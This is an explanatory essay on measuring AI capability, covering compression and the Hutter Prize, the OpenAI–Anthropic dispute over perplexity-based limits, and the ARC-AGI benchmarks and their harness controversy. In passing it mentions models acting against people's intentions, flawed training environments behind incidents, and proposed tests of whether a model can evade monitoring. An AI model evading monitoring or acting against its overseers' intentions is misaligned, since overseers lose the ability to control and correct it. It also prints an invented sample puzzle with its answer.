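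Prediction also has a natural unit, the bit. If a predictor gives probability p to the symbol that comes next, a good compression program can store that symbol in −log₂ p bits. A symbol with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three.

For example, suppose a file contains only the letters A, B, C and D, and a predictor knows how common they are:

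| Letter | Probability | Code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 bit |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 bits |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 bits |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 bits |

No code is the beginning of another, so a computer can read a string of codes without gaps between them. The average length is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits per letter, so 1,000 letters take about 1,750 bits. A predictor that assigns equal probability to all four letters needs 2 bits per letter, or 2,000 in total. A predictor that reverses the probabilities, giving D the highest, needs 2,625 bits, which is worse than treating all the letters as equally likely.

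Good compressors change their predictions at every step. After the letter q in an English text, u may have a probability of 99%, so storing it takes only about 0.014 bits. Arithmetic coding makes such fractions possible by storing many symbols together. To decompress the file, a computer runs the same predictor again and uses the stored bits to determine which symbol came next at each step.

### The Hutter Prize

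Hutter began offering money for better compression in 2006, with a fund of €50,000. Contestants had to compress the first 100 million bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia. In 2020 he raised the fund to €500,000 and changed the file to the first billion bytes.

The compression must be lossless, meaning the program has to reproduce the file exactly. The size of the decompression program counts toward the total, because otherwise a contestant could store all of Wikipedia in the program and submit an empty file. The program may use only one processor core, less than 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, and must finish in roughly 50 hours on the organisers' test machine.

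If L is the previous record and S is the new total size, the winner receives

€500,000 × (1 − S/L)

provided that the improvement is at least 1%. An improvement of exactly 1% therefore pays €5,000, and halving the record would pay €250,000.

The table shows the awards up to September 2024.

| Year | Winner | File | New size in bytes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Alexander Ratushnyak | 100 MB | 17,073,018 | 6.8% |
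| 2007 | Alexander Ratushnyak | 100 MB | 16,481,655 | 3.5% |
| 2009 | Alexander Ratushnyak | 100 MB | 15,949,688 | 3.2% |
| 2017 | Alexander Ratushnyak | 100 MB | 15,284,944 | 4.2% |
| 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | 1 GB | 115,352,938 | 1.1% |
| 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | 1 GB | 114,156,155 | 1.0% |
| 2024 (February) | Kaido Orav | 1 GB | 112,578,322 | 1.4% |
| 2024 (September) | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 1 GB | 110,793,128 | 1.6% |

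The winning programs combine hundreds of small predictors. One might use the last few letters and another the last few words, and each program gives more weight to the predictors that have recently been right.

### Does compressing text take intelligence?

Matt Mahoney, who helps run the prize and wrote the family of compressors that Ratushnyak built on, argued on the AGI mailing list in April 2007 that anyone who accepts the Turing test should accept compression as a test too. To pass for a person, a machine has to estimate how likely a person would be to give each possible reply, and a compressor needs the same probabilities.

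Mahoney's proposed threshold was for a machine to compress a gigabyte of text to about one bit per character. This was his estimate of how well people predict text, based on a guessing game devised by the mathematician Claude Shannon. A gigabyte is roughly the amount of language a person encounters from infancy to adulthood. Mahoney did not allow more text, because a machine could then make up for slow learning with the sheer amount of data. His example was a Google model that simply counted five-word sequences in a huge collection of text.

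Compressors have passed that threshold without becoming intelligent in any ordinary sense. The program that set the September 2024 record compressed the Wikipedia file to 0.89 bits per character, but it cannot hold a conversation. In Mahoney's defence, the file is easier to predict than ordinary prose because it is full of formatting codes and contains thousands of nearly identical, computer-generated articles on American towns. Still, the record shows that reaching one bit per character on such a file is not enough to identify an AGI.

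Mark Waser objected that lossless compression tests the wrong thing, since people can express the same knowledge in an almost unlimited number of ways. A person who remembers that a shop opens at nine has learned what matters, even if they forget whether the sign read "open from 9" or "opening time 9 a.m." A lossless compressor has to store the exact wording. Mahoney replied that this was fair because every contestant has to do it. Waser answered that fairness was irrelevant, and that the requirement makes the problem far harder without any apparent benefit.

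Waser is right that a fair test can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 MB of a 110 MB file records arbitrary choices of wording. A program that saves 10 MB by understanding the content better has cut the rest by 14%, but its score improves by only 9%. A contestant can earn the same prize money by improving predictions of punctuation. Lossless compression is practical to test because a computer can check the result. Mahoney thought a lossy test of text would need people to judge whether the new wording meant the same thing, which seemed more trouble than it was worth. He did propose a lossy test for video, with an audience trying to spot the compressed version, because most of the information in video is noise that nobody can see.

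David Clark raised a different problem. Although people compress knowledge by understanding it, he wrote, it doesn't follow that compressing data produces understanding. A computer that stores a book once and then refers to it a million times by title saves an enormous amount of space without any intelligence. Mahoney reasonably asked what "understanding" would mean in a computer, but his question didn't answer Clark's example.

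In a comment on his 2011 essay with Wigmore, Goertzel objected to the Hutter Prize as a measure of partial progress. He agreed that a humanlike mind connected to a compressor would probably do very well on it. But he thought the best way to make small gains was to adjust existing compressors, which would do little for AGI. He concluded that moderate progress was easy to game, dramatic progress was extremely hard, and there might be nothing feasible in between. He saw the same pattern in the Loebner Prize.

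The prize's history mostly supports him. Ratushnyak's early entries used a dictionary of words prepared for the Wikipedia file, and Margaritov gained ground by rearranging the articles so that similar ones were next to each other. These ideas are clever but specific to one file. Over 11 years, the winning entries for the 100 MB file reduced its compressed size by less than 17% in total.

But if Goertzel meant his argument to cover text prediction in general, he was wrong. Language models made the middling progress he doubted was possible, with each generation predicting text somewhat better and doing more as a result. They did this outside the prize's rules, using enormous amounts of text and computing power.

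### Language models as compressors

Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the connection directly in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They compressed files using predictions from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers called parameters. This reduced the prize's gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip, a common compression program.

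The model had learned mainly from text, but it also compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%. This is good evidence that learning to predict text can produce a fairly general ability to find patterns.

Chinchilla would do terribly in the Hutter Prize, though. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 GB, so the total compressed size would be about 140 times the size of the original file. Mahoney and Hutter count the program because they want to reward learning from a limited amount of text. People who use a language model don't care about counting the program, because they use the same model for millions of tasks.

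In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues examined whether language models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, programming and mathematics, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress related text. The relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 (negative because fewer bits went with higher scores).

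That is a very strong correlation for models from many different organisations. But those models were all made in broadly the same way, and the correlation may not hold for models trained by a new method. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also proves that choosing the model with the best prediction score will not always select the more accurate one, because the score also depends on the model's confidence.

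For example, suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The cautious one always gives the right answer a probability of 45%, so it favours the wrong answer every time. The bold one gives the right answer 99% on nine questions but only 0.01% on the tenth. The bold model gets nine out of ten right, but its one very confident mistake raises its average loss, calculated with natural logarithms, to 0.93, which is worse than the cautious model's 0.80.

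### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using prediction to decide how fast companies should develop AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), described making modern AI as mainly "training a compressor" on a very large amount of data. Pachocki argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

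Developers train a language model by reducing its loss. The average loss over a text is also called log-perplexity, and raising e to that power gives the perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that log-perplexity does not measure success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it tracks how models seem to perform in practice.

Pachocki published results for 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A log-perplexity of 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.7, equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens,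 and 0.76 is a perplexity of 2.1. The model at 0.76 would need 23% fewer bits than GPT-3.5 to store the same code.

Improvement has recently become much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months.

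On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

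One advantage of perplexity is that it can still measure models that can answer every question on an ordinary benchmark, so it does not saturate in the same way. Another is that it reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. This matters because, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations, far below what outsiders had assumed.

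But OpenAI's chart also shows that perplexity can miss gains from later stages of training. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although almost three years separate them. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from those later stages. Scores also depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, which OpenAI changed with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

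Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful, for instance, for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

One problem is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which developers use in the next stage. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Faisal reports these figures:

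| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The losses of the first three differ by no more than 0.002, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that a model with a given loss will usually have at least a certain level of ability, but may have much more.

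These figures are convincing evidence against relying on loss alone, because a safety limit has to catch the capable models that already exist, and this one would have missed o3. They don't show that stopping GPT-4.5 first would have been foolish, since a company could have given it the same kind of further training as o3 and perhaps produced a better model.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes Kaplan's other two objections. Companies could game the limit by changing their training methods in ways that make the loss worse without making the model weaker, giving up almost nothing. A limit on loss could also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

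The two companies disagree less than this suggests, because Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on a common scale, but the Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the size of each step depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. Going from 127 to 137 may not be the same improvement as going from 137 to 147. Loss avoids this problem because it is measured in bits, which have a fixed meaning, but losses are comparable only on the same text. Kaplan warns that people can compare the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves but not their heights,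 because each company tests its models on its own data. Companies that wanted a common limit would therefore have to agree on a test set, keep it out of everyone's training data, and let someone else check the results. Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors inside the companies to verify measurements on models that the public cannot use.

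## What has the ARC Prize measured?

Capability indexes and perplexity both measure how good a finished model is. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can raise it on almost any task without making a system better at learning. He designed a set of puzzles to test how well a system learns something new, and since 2024 the ARC Prize has offered money to people whose programs can solve them.

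### Skill that developers can buy

Developers can make a program skilled by putting their own knowledge into it, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by giving it so much practice that it rarely encounters anything new. When the contest began, ARC Prize (2024) applied this argument to language models, saying that more training data lets a developer "buy" a better score on any benchmark that mainly rewards memory.

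Suppose two students get the same mark in a Spanish exam, one after ten weeks of lessons and the other after ten years. They have equal skill, but the first seems to be a much quicker learner, unless she already spoke Portuguese. To compare how quickly they learn, an examiner would need to know how much each had practised and what each knew beforehand.

Chollet turned this idea into a formula. Leaving out an average over different courses of training, it is

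I = average over tasks of [w × G / (P + E)]

- **w** is the weight that the person doing the measuring gives to the task.
- **G**, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing after someone finds the simplest rule that fits the training examples.
- **P**, the priors, is the share of the solution that the system had before training.
- **E**, the experience, is the amount of relevant information it received during training.

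Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with w = 1 and G = 0.6, and both start with P = 0.1. System A learned from little data (E = 0.2), so it scores 0.6/0.3 = 2. System B needed much more data (E = 1.1), so it scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, defines them by the lengths of shortest programs. His puzzles are a practical substitute. They give the solver only a few examples, which keeps E small. They also require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be counted, which children typically have before age four. This keeps P small and roughly equal for people and machines. The substitute works only if developers cannot prepare their systems for the puzzles in advance, and that condition caused much of the later trouble with the test.

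### A sample puzzle

Here is an invented puzzle in Chollet's format. Each digit is a coloured cell, 0 is black, and a slash ends a row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 2 0 / 0 0 0 / 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 3 2 0 |
| Example 2 | 4 0 0 / 0 0 4 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 4 0 4 |
| Test | 0 0 5 / 0 6 0 / 0 0 1 | ? |

A good guess from the examples is that coloured cells fall until something stops them. A solver might first guess that every coloured cell moves down two rows. That is right for the 2 in the first example, but the 3 stays where it is, and in the second example one of the 4s moves down only one row. In the test grid, the 6 falls to the bottom, the 1 is already there, and the 5 lands on top of the 1. The answer is 0 0 0 / 0 0 5 / 0 6 1.

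Neither example shows one cell landing on another, so the solver has to supply the idea that solid things don't pass through each other, which is the sort of prior knowledge Chollet allows. Another rule, that each column's colour goes into the bottom row, also fits both examples, but it gives no answer for a column with two colours.

The real puzzles are larger. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and usually about three examples. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and an attempt fails if even one cell is wrong.

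### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

Chollet called his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. A 2020 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this remained the main approach for three years.

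Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in June 2024 with more than $1 million. The record by then was only 34%. They said in their announcement that progress toward AGI had stalled and that making language models bigger would not enable them to learn new skills.

ARC Prize (2024) reported that the first year's contest raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%, though nobody reached the 85% required for the grand prize. Much of the gain came from test-time training. Before answering a puzzle, a program makes extra examples, for instance by rotating the grids and swapping the colours, and briefly trains its model on them. This adapts the model to that puzzle, so it doesn't rely only on its earlier training.

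In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that the Foundation had kept from the public, within a $10,000 limit on computing costs. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet wrote that OpenAI's earlier GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%.

This result is good evidence that the test measured something other than model size. Language models had grown enormously since 2019 and their scores had hardly changed, while a model that reasoned at length before answering did well. The Foundation was right that systems would have to adapt during the test. But o3 was still a language model, so the announcement had been too pessimistic about what language models could achieve.

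The score needs some qualification because OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. Unlike a person new to the test, it had already seen the format. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also objects that the puzzles are a very specific kind of problem. Each has one correct answer, which follows from the simplest rule, and the solver never has to explore to find missing information. Chollet himself had warned that ARC-AGI was not an "acid test for AGI".

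### ARC-AGI-2 and the limits of secrecy

The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new puzzles have the same format but are harder, with several steps, rules that depend on each other, and symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3, on its medium setting, scored 53% on the old puzzles and 3% on the new ones, and it treats any score under 5% as noise. The drop suggests that o3 had not learned to infer rules in general, since a person who had would not lose nearly all of that ability when the rules became more complicated.

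NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, had the best score of the 1,455 teams in 2025, solving 24% of the puzzles at a computing cost of $0.20 each. The team trained a fairly small language model on many computer-generated puzzles and then used test-time training.

Some smaller entries were closer to the spirit of Chollet's formula. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and no training before it is given a puzzle. It then spends about 20 minutes searching for the shortest description of that one puzzle. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 set. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle.

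Commercial models scored higher but cost more. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a puzzle. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by putting the model in a refinement loop, which increased the cost from $0.81 to about $31 a puzzle.

In a refinement loop, a model writes a program for a puzzle, runs it on the examples and fixes the mistakes. In the puzzle with the falling cells, it might first write a program that moves everything down two rows, get the second example wrong, and try again. This works well because the examples include the answers, so the loop can check a rule without help.

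In 2025 the Foundation also found signs that models had learned ARC's format. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, and the Foundation's instructions did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour. But Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning, and it matched the other colours to their numbers correctly too. ARC material must have been well represented in its training data.

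Knowing the colours isn't enough to solve a puzzle. Practice is a bigger worry. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. The hidden puzzles will then be close to ones the model has practised, even though it has never seen them. In Chollet's terms, E has become very large, and the score no longer reflects efficient learning. The hand-written fetch program that worried Goertzel had the same advantage. The Foundation believes such practice helped, by accident or by design, but does not know how much.

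### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win and has to find out by acting. This addresses the criticism that the earlier puzzles required no exploration.

Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. To check that two games were different enough, they tried to write one program that solved both. If that program was at most half as long as two separate solutions together, the games were probably too similar.

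The Foundation published only 25 of the games, which are easier than the rest. It tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which the models' makers might conceivably see because the tests run on their servers. Another 55 are for the competition, where entries run without internet access. The hidden games have many mechanics that the public ones lack, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with ARC-AGI-2.

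### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, compared with people who are also playing for the first time. If a typical person completes a level in h actions and the machine takes a, the machine's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, one that takes ten times as many gets 1%, and one that doesn't complete the level gets zero. The 1.15 limit stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15 as the maximum for a level.

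Later levels count for more. For a game with n levels, of which the machine completes the first k, the game score is

E = min[(1 + … + k)/(1 + … + n), (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ)/(1 + … + n)]

(This E has nothing to do with the experience in Chollet's formula.) Suppose a machine plays a five-level game as follows:

| Level | Typical person's actions | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
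| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1/15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2/15 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3/15 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4/15 |
| 5 | 40 | did not finish | 0 | 5/15 |

The weighted average is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0)/15, or about 32%. The first term in the formula limits a machine that completes four levels to 10/15, or 67%, however fast it is. The final score is the average over all the games.

Under these rules, only actions that affect the game count, so a system is not penalized for thinking longer. The score therefore measures how efficiently a system gathers experience, which is one part of Chollet's idea, but not how much computing power it uses. The Foundation reports costs separately.

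At launch the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### How well people do

ARC Prize (2026) announced the games with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two numbers are on different scales. The human figure means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. The AI figure is an average score that also penalises wasted actions.

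Individual people do much worse than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the public games that add up to 145 complete wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI estimated from the logs that the average tester would score 48% under the official formula.

The comparison with a "typical person" is also stricter than it sounds, because the Foundation calculates h only from players who completed the level. It originally used the second-best player's result, then switched to the median because one lucky run could set the standard for everybody. The switch raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

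ARC-AGI-2 has a similar problem. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that its human score of 100% also means that at least two testers solved each puzzle. The essay estimates from the Foundation's data that the average tester solved at most 53% of the semi-private puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the average human score at 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-1.

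Some of those failures may reflect a lack of effort. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn more by skipping the hard ones. The essay also suggests that some puzzles may have more than one reasonable answer, although probably not many do, given the later scores above 90%.

The Foundation's basic claim holds despite these objections, since ordinary people without training did, between them, solve every task. At launch, the models scored far below even the average person. But most people would score well below 100% on either test, so a machine can pass the average person long before it reaches 100%.

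### The 2026 competition

The Foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 8,466 teams took part and that the separate contest for papers drew 708 entries, up from 90 in 2025. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24% a year earlier. Chen won about $450,000 in all.

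The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered a $150,000 bonus to the first eligible entry to reach 85%, but according to Faisal, the four teams shared it. Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

Nobody won the $700,000 ARC-AGI-3 Grand Prize. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, a program must be open source and score 100% while running offline on limited hardware to win, and unclaimed money carries over to the next contest.

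One of the highest-scoring entries needed a lot of engineering to work within these limits. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes shrinking an open model of 176 billion parameters to fit the contest's hardware by removing parts of the network and storing much of the rest at three bits per number. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model separately wrote and tested programs that transform the grids. Another stage compared their solutions and revised the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which uses different puzzles from the final ranking.

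In the games, Frieder's agents tested guesses about the rules by trying a few actions at a time. They kept files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful code to consult later. The agents scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a single graphics processor and nine hours. Frieder credits a combination of many choices rather than any one component.

Tufa Labs had already won a mid-season prize in June. ARC Prize (2026) describes that entry as a small open model that treated each game as a programming problem. It wrote Python code to examine the grid, took an action, looked at the result and continued. The team found that the model did better when it improvised than when it used hand-made tools.

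These methods are very different from those that worked a year earlier. Tufa Labs won the 2025 preview contest with 12.58% by training a network to predict which actions would change the screen, then exploring widely in the hope of winning by chance. The 2026 entries tried to work out the rules, as the designers wanted. But the entrants also knew the format and built their software for it, so their scores still partly reflect human preparation.

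### The dispute over harnesses

A language model always runs inside a harness, the software that passes it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In 2026 the Foundation and OpenAI disagreed about how much of this software a fair test should include.

The Foundation initially allowed almost no harness on its official leaderboard. Each model received a short instruction to win the game and could carry forward what it wrote in its replies. The Foundation restricted harnesses because it defines general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that nobody specially prepared the system for, and a designer who knows the games can build a strategy for them into the harness. To show this, it published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

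In a less extreme case, a team at Duke University built a harness around a few of the games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game outside that group, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The Foundation concluded that success on games that suit a harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

In July OpenAI blamed the Foundation's own harness for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3. The model had scored 7.8%, although it had solved an open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its earlier moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest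 part of the record when the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the model's reasoning and using compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products, and neither gives the model any information about the games.

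Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder, an AI news site, quoted him as saying that general settings were fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and were available to all the company's customers. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make the comparison unequal, but found this acceptable as long as everyone reported settings and costs clearly.

The Foundation now publishes two kinds of score, one from its standard harness and one from a "provider adapter". The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The first scores in the table come from ARC Prize's September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal.

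| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model to reach 100% with an adapter. There is no adapter score for Claude, so these figures can't show which model would score higher if each used its best set-up.

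The argument for the standard harness is that it keeps the surrounding software the same, so a difference between two scores must come from the models or from how well they suit that software. The argument for the adapter is that developers train these models to build on their earlier reasoning, and customers use them that way. People who play the games also remember what they were just thinking.

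OpenAI has the better case if the aim is to find out what a system can do. Chollet defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and there is no obvious reason to remove the system's memory before testing it. The standard score is still useful as a narrower measure of how well a model manages on notes alone, which could matter to a customer whose software works the same way.

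This argument doesn't justify every harness. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games using NVIDIA's software, more than six times its score on the official harness. The software has the model predict the result of each set of actions, and includes a 50-line guide. This approach might work well on other tasks, but a score on the public games cannot show that, because the software's designers could study those games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in testing its own tools and calls the private games the decisive test.

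Techniques can also move from the harness into the model. Researchers at Google first used prompts to make language models reason step by step, and OpenAI later trained its models to do so without such prompts. The Foundation expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to become part of commercial models in the same way.

### Do models learn the intended rules?

A model can produce a correct grid without using the intended rule. In the sample puzzle, a program that moves colours to the bottom row would get many similar test grids right without any notion of falling. To find out whether a model is using the intended rule, someone has to examine its reasoning or test it on cases where the two rules give different answers.

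The ARC Prize Foundation read the records of 160 ARC-AGI-3 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and found three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI later studied GPT-5.6 Sol's games and blamed much of that model's confusion on lost memory. Recurring reasoning errors may therefore come from the test conditions as well as from the model.

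The Foundation's report on GPT-6 Astra describes much better reasoning. The model expressed the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the state and plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That would be very hard without a fairly accurate idea of the rules, because a player who misunderstands a game wastes moves. The games are better evidence of such understanding than the puzzles, since a wrong rule will usually fail within a few moves.

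Researchers disagree about what made the games hard. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models could see the grids well enough, because a model that had completely failed one game solved it with the Duke harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that performance depends more on perception than on planning. If that is right, some of the improvement since March may come from better ways of reading a grid of numbers, a useful ability but not the one the designers set out to test.

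It is also unclear how far success in such games extends. They have simple controls, nothing moves until the player acts, and each is designed to be solvable in about 20 minutes. Real problems often have none of these features. According to Faisal, the Foundation's team sees the same abilities (setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring) in recent mathematical work such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude. But GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve an open mathematical problem when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so the score is not a reliable guide to mathematical ability.

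### ARC-AGI-4

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first three months of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

The Foundation plans to replace each test as machines master it. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Replacing the tests is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, and it guards against developers who train for last year's version. But it doesn't set a threshold in advance, because a system that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 has not met Chollet's condition if somebody can still devise ARC-AGI-4.

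Invention may also be harder to fit into this scheme than puzzles or games. The earlier tests used tasks that untrained people could solve in minutes, but most people do not produce a new idea on demand in a 90-minute session. Scoring will be harder too, because a computer can easily compare two grids or count moves but would need some way to judge whether an idea is new and good.

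## Can tests of human abilities show how far a machine has come?

Chollet's puzzles and games mostly test one ability, working out unfamiliar rules. Psychologists have tests for many others, such as memory, vocabulary and speed, and more than a century of results from people. Several groups have adapted these tests for machines, hoping to find out which human abilities a system has and how far it is from having them all.

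### Why one number works for people

An IQ test combines scores on several small tests into one number. That number is informative because people who do well on one of the tests, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on the others, such as rotating shapes in their heads. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

Suppose every pair of tests has a correlation of r, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between a person's average on n tests and her score on one further test is then

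r / √[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n]

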